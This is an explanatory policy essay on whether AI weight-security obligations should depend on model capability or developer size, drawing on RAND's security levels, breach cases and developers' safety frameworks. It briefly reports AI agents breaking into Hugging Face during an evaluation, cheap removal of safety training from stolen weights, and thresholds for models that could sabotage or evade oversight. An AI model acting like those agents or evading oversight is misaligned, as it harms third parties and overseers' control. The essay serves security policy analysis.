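# Should AI weight security duties depend on the model's capability or the developer's size?

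## What weight security duties are and two ways to grade them

A weight security duty is a legal or agreed obligation to protect an AI model's weights from theft, leakage or tampering. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so any person or organisation with a usable copy (a holder) can run the model. The developer is the first holder, but a cloud company that hosts the model, a business that licenses it and an evaluator that tests it may also have copies.

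Lawmakers, and companies that make voluntary commitments, must decide who has to protect model weights and how well. One approach grades the duty by the size of the developer and spares small firms some or all of it. The other grades it by what the model can do, regardless of who holds it. The choice matters because strong protection is expensive, but the theft of a dangerous model can harm people who never dealt with the firm that lost it.

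### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, compares building a leading model with stealing one. Building one from scratch takes training data, algorithmic know-how and a great deal of computing. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

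A developer can monitor how customers use a model and cut off those who abuse it, but it loses this control over a stolen copy, which the thief can run unobserved. Many of the remaining safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the modified model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews early experiments in which one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another overcame safety training with roughly a hundred examples.

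Developers have since looked for defences that still work when someone else has the weights. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Such measures mainly concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model may have relied on monitoring instead, and theft of the weights would remove that protection.

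Nobody can recall copies of stolen weights. Hosting sites can take down a model, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix flaws in copies it does not control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from released weights as both international and irreversible. A fine or prosecution after a theft may deter the next careless holder, but it cannot recover the weights, so a weight security duty has to prevent the theft. For the same reason, the duty has no point once a developer has published the weights. RAND's framework excludes such models, along with any others whose weights are not critical to secure.

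### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed against the attacker class of the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A typical measure |
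|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication on staff accounts |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
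| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

To decide what each level should include, RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the attack it protects against becomes feasible. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the upper levels add redundancy as well as new measures. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

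The SL4 measure in the table works because weight files are large. Copying a two-terabyte model out through a channel that hardware limits to one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. But RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

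The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme was the view that SL3's measures would hold off every attacker, and at the other was the view that no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. A rule that requires SL2 therefore has a fairly settled meaning, but experts still dispute how a developer could meet one that requires SL5.

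According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

### The record of known thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but there had been leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two statements are consistent if leaks don't count as thefts, though the result for the developer is much the same.

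A case from October 2026 comes closer to theft. Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the company discovered a first intrusion on October 6, which investigators traced to a financially motivated criminal group. On October 23 attackers attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and the next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own program. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) lists "incomplete models" among the material affected in a limited set of accounts. A Chinese report, 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies the unfinished model weights of a few customers.

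Criminals have now reached weights, but the case is weak evidence that they are seeking dangerous models. 杨 says the attackers aimed to steal and resell access tokens, the credentials that let a customer use a model. None of these accounts indicates that a finished frontier model was taken. The case is more informative about the companies that hold weights. Fireworks was storing customers' weights, and the second intrusion came through a supplier's systems.

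Two other kinds of incident are easy to confuse with weight theft. One is a breach of a model-sharing platform, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The other is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American models. Distillation transfers ability without taking the weights, so securing the weight files does not prevent it. RAND still includes it among its 38 attack routes and recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials may make.

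The short record of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, because it would miss the most skilled thieves first. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

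### Duties to protect, to report and to be audited

"Weight security" can refer to three separate duties. A duty to protect requires the holder of the weights to meet a security standard, such as SL3. A duty to report requires it to tell a regulator, its customers or other developers when something has gone wrong. A duty to be audited requires it to let someone check its compliance. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review, by an organisation's own staff or an independent third party, of whether the organisation or a system complies with the relevant standards or procedures.

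A holder can owe one of these duties without the others. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had carried it out during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the episode shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office.

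Reporting a breach can help affected companies limit the damage from an intrusion they could not have prevented, as the Fireworks breaches show. According to Greig, the software company Notion heard of the incident on November 2, cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its data there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data.

An "exemption for small firms" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the duty. An exemption from outside audits does not change the required level of protection, but it leaves nobody to confirm that the firm has reached it. An exemption from the duty to protect weights makes them easier to steal. An exemption from reporting saves the firm comparatively little work and may keep the regulator from learning that the other exemptions were a mistake.

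### Grading by size and grading by capability

RAND's scale describes how much protection a holder has, and RAND says explicitly that it does not determine how much a given holder should have. A rule has to set that level, and it can do so in two basic ways.

A size threshold is based on the developer's annual revenue, research spending or a similar figure, and it applies to every model the developer has. The duty therefore changes as the developer grows or shrinks. If a large company buys a small one, the small company's weights may immediately come under the full duty even though the weights haven't changed.

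A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A typical test is whether it could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The duty applies to the weights and can bind everyone who holds them, so a small licensee that runs a dangerous model on its own machines owes the same protection as the developer that trained it. A size rule written only for developers might miss both that licensee and a host such as Fireworks, however large.

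Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for both the developer's size and the model's capability, though it directly measures neither. It is linked to size because only a rich organisation can pay for a very large training run, and to capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. It is also practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For a standard language model, engineers estimate roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations.

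The two uses can lead to different results. Bengio and colleagues note that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, which a count of operations in the original run leaves out. The wording of a rule also affects whom it covers. A rule for "any developer that has carried out a run of 10^26 operations" covers firms that have done such training, while a rule for "any model that took 10^26 operations to train" can also cover a firm that holds such a model but never trained anything. Current statutes combine these tests in several ways.

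### Four invented holders

Four imaginary companies illustrate the difference. Each developed its own model and has not published the weights. Alder is a large AI firm with billions of dollars in revenue, and its model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Birch has forty employees, little revenue and an equally dangerous model. Cedar is as large as Alder, but its model only writes product descriptions for online shops. Dogwood is a start-up of Birch's size with a model that drills schoolchildren in spelling. Cedar's and Dogwood's models are "harmless" in the sense that a thief would gain no dangerous ability from the weights, though Cedar may still have good commercial reasons to guard them.

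| Holder | Developer | Model | Duty if graded by size | Duty if graded by capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large | Dangerous | Full | Full |
| Birch | Small | Dangerous | Light or none | Full |
| Cedar | Large | Harmless | Full | Light or none |
| Dogwood | Small | Harmless | Light or none | Light or none |

Both methods put Alder under the full duty and spare Dogwood, but they differ on Birch and Cedar. Grading by size leaves Birch's dangerous model weakly defended and makes Cedar spend money guarding a model whose theft would endanger nobody. Grading by capability avoids both problems if someone can reliably tell Birch's model from Dogwood's in time, but it makes Birch pay for security designed for a company like Alder.

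Under a compute threshold, the answer in the two disputed cases depends on how each model was trained. If Birch made its model by distilling a stronger one, its own training run may fall far below the threshold. Cedar could exceed the threshold by using a lot of compute to train a shop-writing model.

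## The case for exempting small developers

The argument for exempting a small firm like Birch is about cost. A security duty that Alder could easily afford might take a large share of Birch's budget. If enough small firms left the market as a result, only a few large companies would remain.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz proposes separating small developers from large ones by revenue, while a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, proposes doing so by research spending. The firm's argument is mainly about the cost of complying with AI rules in general, and the paper is mainly about how to structure regulation of the most advanced developers. Although neither focuses on weight security, lawmakers could use either threshold to decide who must protect weights.

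### Revenue as the dividing line

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that complex rules force start-ups to spend money on lawyers, accountants and audits instead of on their products. Large platforms have more staff and money to absorb the same work. They expect this to produce a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers. They write that many policymakers share this worry and try to spare start-ups by adding thresholds to bills. Their main claim is that thresholds based on training cost or computing power fail to do this.

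A cost threshold is harder to apply to AI models than to buildings. An expensive building almost always has a large builder, and its cost is easy to assign to that builder. An AI model may have several developers. One company pays for pre-training, in which the model learns general abilities from a huge dataset. Another may pay to fine-tune it on selected examples, and a third to improve it further through feedback on its answers. If a developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million to pre-train, it is unclear whether the developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million. The same problem arises with distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. If a regulator included the stronger model's cost, it could push a start-up over the threshold.

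The cost of the final training run is also a poor measure of total spending. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost comes earlier, in data preparation, experiments and failed runs. They give the example of a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's open-weight models. They put the cost of the final run at under $1,000, but the total at closer to $1 billion if all the related research at both companies is included. They argue that if such earlier costs were included, even a $100 million threshold would cover start-ups, because investors give them large sums to spend on training.

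Appenzeller and Perault object that compute thresholds go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters. Two years later, developers were using open models with up to 670 billion. Pause AI's proposal limited model size rather than training compute, but a fixed compute threshold has the same weakness because it covers more developers as computing improves. Regulators can raise the threshold, as the EU's AI Act allows, but Appenzeller and Perault doubt that regulators can keep pace.

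Revenue, by contrast, shows that a company has brought a product to market and found customers, so it can afford lawyers and audits. A revenue threshold is also simpler to administer than an estimate of who paid for which stage of training. The authors admit that a low threshold, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would still catch start-ups. They look more favourably on a Texas proposal set at $100 billion and on a $550 billion cutoff from a competition bill in Congress. At those levels the exemption would cover far more than small firms, including even Alder.

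Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the exemption it proposes, because its funds invest in start-ups that could save money under it. Its argument may still be right, but its claims about cost need checking against sources with less at stake.

Some of the argument is also weaker when the duty is to protect weights. Who paid for which stage of training matters only if the rule depends on cost. If the rule applied to anyone holding the weights, regulators would need to establish only who has a usable copy. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a thief can take the weights on the day training ends, when the model may have earned nothing. A revenue threshold takes effect late in a company's development, after it has built a model and sold access to it, and Appenzeller and Perault count this as an advantage.

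### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie paper that Dean Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office, includes sample wording for such rules. They would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the two tests.

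They prefer such a test partly because a company's budget changes more slowly than its technology. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Much of the improvement came from newer training methods and from the computing the model used while answering.

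A compute rule must also specify what counts as training, such as whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If states answered differently, a model could be covered in one state but not in another, and developers could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Lawmakers without technical expertise would find it easier to follow annual spending.

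A rule could avoid these proxies by applying directly to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new legal duties. A spending test avoids this problem because a firm's duties don't depend on what it finds in its models.

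A high enough spending threshold exempts small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan give three reasons to support this: start-ups can experiment more freely, the market faces less pressure to concentrate, and regulators can use their limited expertise where it is most needed. They count only five to ten companies developing frontier systems in the United States. The third reason is persuasive for security duties, since a regulator with a few capable inspectors could examine ten companies properly but would struggle with several hundred.

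Their other main claim is that regulators should focus on a firm's procedures and activities as a whole, and they compare AI developers with banks. A drug's maker seldom does anything to make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because it provides a continuing service, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

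Several of their examples concern security. A developer might guard a powerful research technique so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build advanced models. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Rules about a particular model's properties would not address any of these failures. They could also miss a danger that arises from two models together, such as a capable agent that lacks hazardous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

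This reasoning applies well to weight security because many of the measures in RAND's security levels cover the whole organisation, including staff training, background checks, office device controls and supplier reviews. A background check, for example, protects every model the employee can access.

Developers can, however, confine the strictest measures to particular models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers and security specialists. Its design keeps the most sensitive models in isolated "weight enclaves" and lets lower-risk models run outside them. A developer with one dangerous model and ten harmless ones would have to isolate only the dangerous one.

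The case for regulating procedures also does not justify exempting small firms. Birch has procedures too, and a failure in them could expose its dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which company-wide duties apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute or cost threshold, and they say it could be a sensible intermediate step. Statutes such as California's SB 53 also combine tests of the model and the firm. The exemption therefore has to rest on their arguments about the threshold, which concern stable measurement, the burden on start-ups and the scarcity of inspectors.

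Ball and Ramakrishnan address one objection to a spending threshold, that a developer might split its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. They answer that courts and regulators already handle such tricks in other fields. Banking rules, for example, treat companies under common control as one. They add that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

They consider the other objection more serious. Models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and their developers might spend far less than $1 billion. The authors think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary in that world, but say they have no very good answer for the remaining developers, including Birch.

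### What the security levels cost

Both arguments depend on the assumption that heavy duties would be too expensive for small firms. Nobody appears to have published the full cost of meeting SL3 or SL4, so this assumption is hard to test directly. The available evidence consists of minimum staffing levels, official estimates for a related defence standard, and a rough figure for building SL5 facilities.

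| Level | Security staff | Lead time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | No figure | No full figure; related defence requirements cost a small contractor an estimated $2.7 million once and $490,000 a year |
| SL4 | About 100 or more | No figure | No figure |
| SL5 | At least as many as SL4 | Years; the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale national facilities; no figure for one company |

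Almost any firm can meet the lowest security levels. RAND allows the security team at SL1 to be one person. SL2 requires qualified people on call at all hours, but they can work for an outside contractor. A firm that keeps its weights with a standard cloud provider already meets the SL2 requirement for guarded data centres.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of protecting research know-how. It defines five parallel levels and describes the first two as basic hygiene that most organisations handling sensitive AI techniques could put in place quickly. Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt a small firm from all security duties, although it may be a good reason to exempt it from the higher levels.

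Size begins to matter at SL3. For companies with more than 480 employees, the 5% rule sets the number of security specialists, but at smaller companies the two-dozen minimum applies and takes up a growing share of the staff as size falls. If Birch added 24 specialists to its forty employees, they would make up three-eighths of its staff. At least one would need direct experience with hacking groups as capable as those that states run. Birch would also have to hire a highly skilled outside team to attack its systems, and keep its weights on machines not shared with a cloud provider's other customers.

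A small firm does have one advantage at this level, because it has fewer people whose access it might need to restrict. RAND's version of SL3 allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 to make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to limit access to a few dozen people. A large developer might have to take access away from hundreds of researchers, but Birch has only forty employees.

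The best available cost figures come from American defence contracting. RAND's SL3 includes the measures in the top level of a Department of Defense scheme for verifying that contractors protect sensitive government information, established by *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The Pentagon estimated that the engineering work for the top level would cost a small organisation $2.7 million initially and $490,000 in recurring costs, according to the defence news site DefenseScoop. For a large organisation, the figures were $21.1 million and $4.1 million, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DOD Releases Cost Projections for CMMC 2.0 Implementation*.

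These figures are only a partial guide to the cost of SL3. They cover the engineering work that the top CMMC level adds to the levels below it, so a firm starting from nothing would pay more. SL3 also requires the larger security team and special controls on access to weights. Still, the estimates suggest that much of the cost depends on the organisation's size, since the large contractor's bill is about eight times the small one's.

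The defence scheme also ties security duties to what a company holds. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024), the requirements apply to contracts under which a contractor or subcontractor processes, stores or transmits the protected information. The office, which represents small businesses within the US government, filed a letter explaining their concerns when the Pentagon proposed the rule.

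SL4 would be out of reach for most small firms acting alone. It would require a security team of about 100, two and a half times Birch's present workforce. At least ten members would need experience with the most capable hacking groups, in both attack and defence, and some would have to be able to find previously unknown software flaws of global importance. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services could not meet the storage requirements, though a specialised service might. The company would also have to vet its investors and let its security team block decisions that developers or managers wanted. These measures cost money and slow research, though RAND's experts differed widely on how much.

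At SL5, time becomes as much of an obstacle as money. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft calls for shielded rooms built to standards that US intelligence agencies use for classified work, and for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Chip designers must add such features before manufacturing begins, so a developer must request them years ahead. The task force wants leading developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and says they need to start now to have that ability by 2028 or 2029.

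The only large cost figure is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. The US government would own these data centres and run them with private partners, so the figure is not an estimate of what a single company would pay.

The evidence on SL5 gives little support for exempting small developers, because even the largest would probably need government help to meet it. For instance, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without that help. If being unable to pay excused a small developer from SL5, it would probably excuse the largest ones too.

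Nevo also proposes that the government first build small prototype facilities, which could take in models found after training to need exceptional protection. A firm like Birch could then move its weights there without building its own secure data centre, provided the government built the facility and agreed to accept them.

### A fixed bill for two firms

Small firms fear security duties because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of their revenue. Suppose that protecting a dangerous model costs $20 million a year, whoever holds it. That is 4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million. The larger company might absorb the cost, while the smaller one might have to raise prices, abandon research or stop developing the model.

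The $20 million figure is invented but not absurd. Assuming each security employee costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the minimum team for SL3 would cost $7.2 million a year and a team of 100 for SL4 would cost $30 million. Equipment, buildings and outside testing would add to these costs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both firms pay the same amount. If the smaller firm's bill were one-eighth of the larger firm's, as in the Pentagon's estimates, it would pay $2.5 million, or 5% of its revenue, and the two firms would carry nearly equal burdens. Actual costs probably fall between these cases. Spending on laptops and background checks rises with the number of employees, but a minimum team or a specially built interface to the weights costs much the same for any firm. Fixed costs matter more at the higher security levels, so the case for relief is stronger at SL4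 than at SL2.

Exemption is only one way to relieve a smaller firm of a heavy security burden. A government could also give the firm more time, subsidise its security or offer it space in a secure facility. An exemption costs the treasury nothing, but a subsidy or a shared facility can protect the firm's budget without weakening security.

Much of the burden that Appenzeller and Perault describe is legal and accounting work. A lawmaker could cut some of that work for small firms, for instance by simplifying paperwork, without changing the security standard they have to meet.

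### Wealthy developers without revenue

The main objection to revenue thresholds is that revenue measures a firm's ability to pay, not the harm a theft would do. If companies with revenues of $50 million and $5 billion hold identical weights, a thief gains the same abilities by robbing either one. The 4% and 40% in the example compare the burden on two companies but leave out the people a stolen model might harm.

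Outsiders who could be harmed by a security breach have little influence over a developer's security budget. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the possible harm when someone compromises their AI systems, and that companies that spend heavily on security lose ground to competitors that don't. Both pressures lead firms to spend less than society would want. They affect large and small developers alike, but an exemption would free only the small ones from the legal duty that counteracts them.

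Revenue can also be a poor measure of ability to pay. A fifth hypothetical company, Elm, has raised $3 billion from investors and spends $1.2 billion a year on research, but has no product or revenue. Its model is as dangerous as Alder's. Any revenue threshold would exempt Elm, although a $20 million security bill would be less than 2% of its research spending.

The circumstances that could produce a company like Elm appear in Andreessen Horowitz's own argument. Appenzeller and Perault say that small developers attract large investments because they need to spend heavily on training to compete. They worry that revenue may make a start-up look richer than it is, since most of the income may go straight back into building the product. In Elm's case, however, revenue makes the company look poorer than it is.

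The problem may grow as developers use AI to do their own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the value of a leading model will come more from work inside the company that built it and less from serving customers. A developer might then keep its most powerful model only for internal use. The model would earn no direct revenue, but it would be among the most valuable things a foreign government could steal.

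A threshold based on research spending works better for Elm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover the company before it sold anything, because its budget is $1.2 billion. If lawmakers want to exempt firms that cannot afford security, research spending is a better test than revenue for developers like Elm. But a company spending $900 million would still be exempt, and as training costs fall, more firms may be able to build capable models while staying below any fixed threshold.

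Neither test covers Birch, which has little revenue and a small research budget. It has a strong case for relief from SL4, because it could not staff the required team, but a weak one for relief from SL2, because it could rent most of what it needs. The case for relief from SL3 is less clear, because investors might pay for two dozen security specialists if they expected the model to earn enough. A firm without such backing would have to find a better-protected host, get public help or give up the model.

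## The case for following the model's capability

The opposing view focuses on the people a stolen model could harm rather than the firm that has to guard it. It holds that the harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do, and that a thief can do the same things with the model no matter who trained it. Equally capable models therefore need equal protection, whatever the size of their developers.

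### The argument from equal harm

The first step needs refining, because the harm from a theft depends on how much more the thief can do afterwards than before. If anyone can download a model with the same abilities, stealing another one adds little. The gain from stealing a model can therefore shrink as other developers publish similar ones, even if its weights don't change.

One objection to the second step is that a holder's size affects how likely a theft is. Alder is famous and attracts many attackers, while few hackers have heard of Birch. That may be a reason for Alder to do more than the minimum, but it is a weak reason for Birch to do less, because obscurity is a poor defence for a company that has to advertise its model's abilities to sell them.

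Some invented figures illustrate the third step. Suppose the theft of a model would cause $10 billion of harm, and better security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. The security would prevent an expected $100 million of harm a year. If it costs $20 million a year, as in the earlier example of two firms, it is worth buying. This calculation does not depend on the developer's revenue, although revenue affects whether the developer can pay for the security without help.

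By the same calculation, security that cost $200 million a year would be a bad bargain at either company. Equal harm is a reason to hold Alder and Birch to the same standard, but it does not determine how high that standard should be.

### How three developers match security to ability

Three leading developers have built capability thresholds into their own safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. For each one, Google recommends a minimum security level for every frontier developer, based on RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) lists four thresholds and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it significantly increases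 an existing risk and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

The thresholds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to compare.

| What the model can do | Google | Anthropic, for the industry | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | High controls |
| Help skilled teams make new ones | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | Halt development until a Critical standard exists |
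| Greatly assist major cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | High controls, or a halt at Critical |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ (exploratory) | No threshold | Not covered |
| Speed up AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if the pace of progress doubles | High controls |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Halt development until a Critical standard exists |

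"SL2+" is Google's addition to RAND's scale, which builds on SL2 with defences against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google's examples include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, mock attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups, and staff ready to respond to a break-in at any hour. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its measures, so two companies could both describe their security as SL3 while doing different things.

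OpenAI does not use RAND's scale. Its High controls include encryption, isolated workloads, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. These are recognisably good practice, but OpenAI does not specify in the list which class of attacker they should stop.

### Why more dangerous does not always mean more secure

Birch's model belongs in the first row of the table, where the recommendations are surprisingly modest. Google accepts that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But the people who would gain most from the model have few resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3, the class that includes crime syndicates and industrial spies.

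Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard in ASL-3, the set of safeguards it applies to models in this row. It was concerned about a danger that required large numbers of people to use an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by using deceptive prompts to bypass a model's safeguards than by stealing the weights. Google, however, added defences against insiders in April 2026.

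Both arguments have a gap, because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and many novices could then run the model without safeguards. The criminals who broke into Fireworks were reportedly looking for access tokens to resell, so a resale market for weights is plausible. If resale is likely, the security level should depend on the most capable thief who could profit from the model, and SL2+ may be too low.

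For cyberattacks and manipulation, Google gives a different reason for stopping at SL2+. It expects that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. It thinks manipulation would cause harm more slowly, leaving society time to respond. In both cases it concludes that the benefits of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. Google therefore weighs the burden of protection against the danger, as advocates of size thresholds do, but it does so for each type of model rather than for each firm.

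The first of Anthropic's two SL4 thresholds concerns new biological and chemical weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world. The likely users of such a model would also be capable of stealing it. Anthropic says that developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime.

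The second threshold concerns models that automate research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic will treat a model as reaching it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably results from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A thief with such a model could use it to build stronger ones. Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 and wants protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

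Google puts models that substantially accelerate AI progress at SL3, one level lower. It argues that the acceleration will come from models working together within a company's systems and procedures, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. It moves to SL4 when a model can do all the work of any Google team that researches AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. A thief with enough computing power might then quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities.

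Not every dangerous ability calls for stronger protection against theft. Anthropic's remaining threshold covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and might carry out sabotage. The danger comes from what the system does where it is already running, so Anthropic recommends monitoring, code review and limits on the system's access, and gives no RAND level. Google likewise sets no fixed security level for models that can evade basic oversight.

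Together, the recommendations suggest that the right level of security depends on how much harm a stolen model could do, which thieves would want it and how well society could respond, so a single line between "dangerous" and "harmless" models would be too crude. Lawmakers could set a separate security level for each capability, as Google has, and apply it to small and large developers alike.

### The difference between a recommendation and a promise

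Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all large developers, and strict security rules could burden their smaller rivals more. They also have an interest in keeping the required security levels low, because they would be the first to pay for higher ones. Their policies are useful evidence that developers can write rules that match security to capability, but weaker evidence that they will follow those rules when doing so becomes expensive.

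In its policy, Anthropic separates what it recommends for the industry from what it promises to do itself. For new biological and chemical weapons, it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, applied to more kinds of use. For automated research, it promises to fund ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development and publish reports with outside review. It does not promise to reach SL4, and says it cannot commit on its own to the industry recommendations while competitors might ignore them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

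Google also allows itself exceptions. It may accept a lower security level than the one it recommends if it judges the existing level adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

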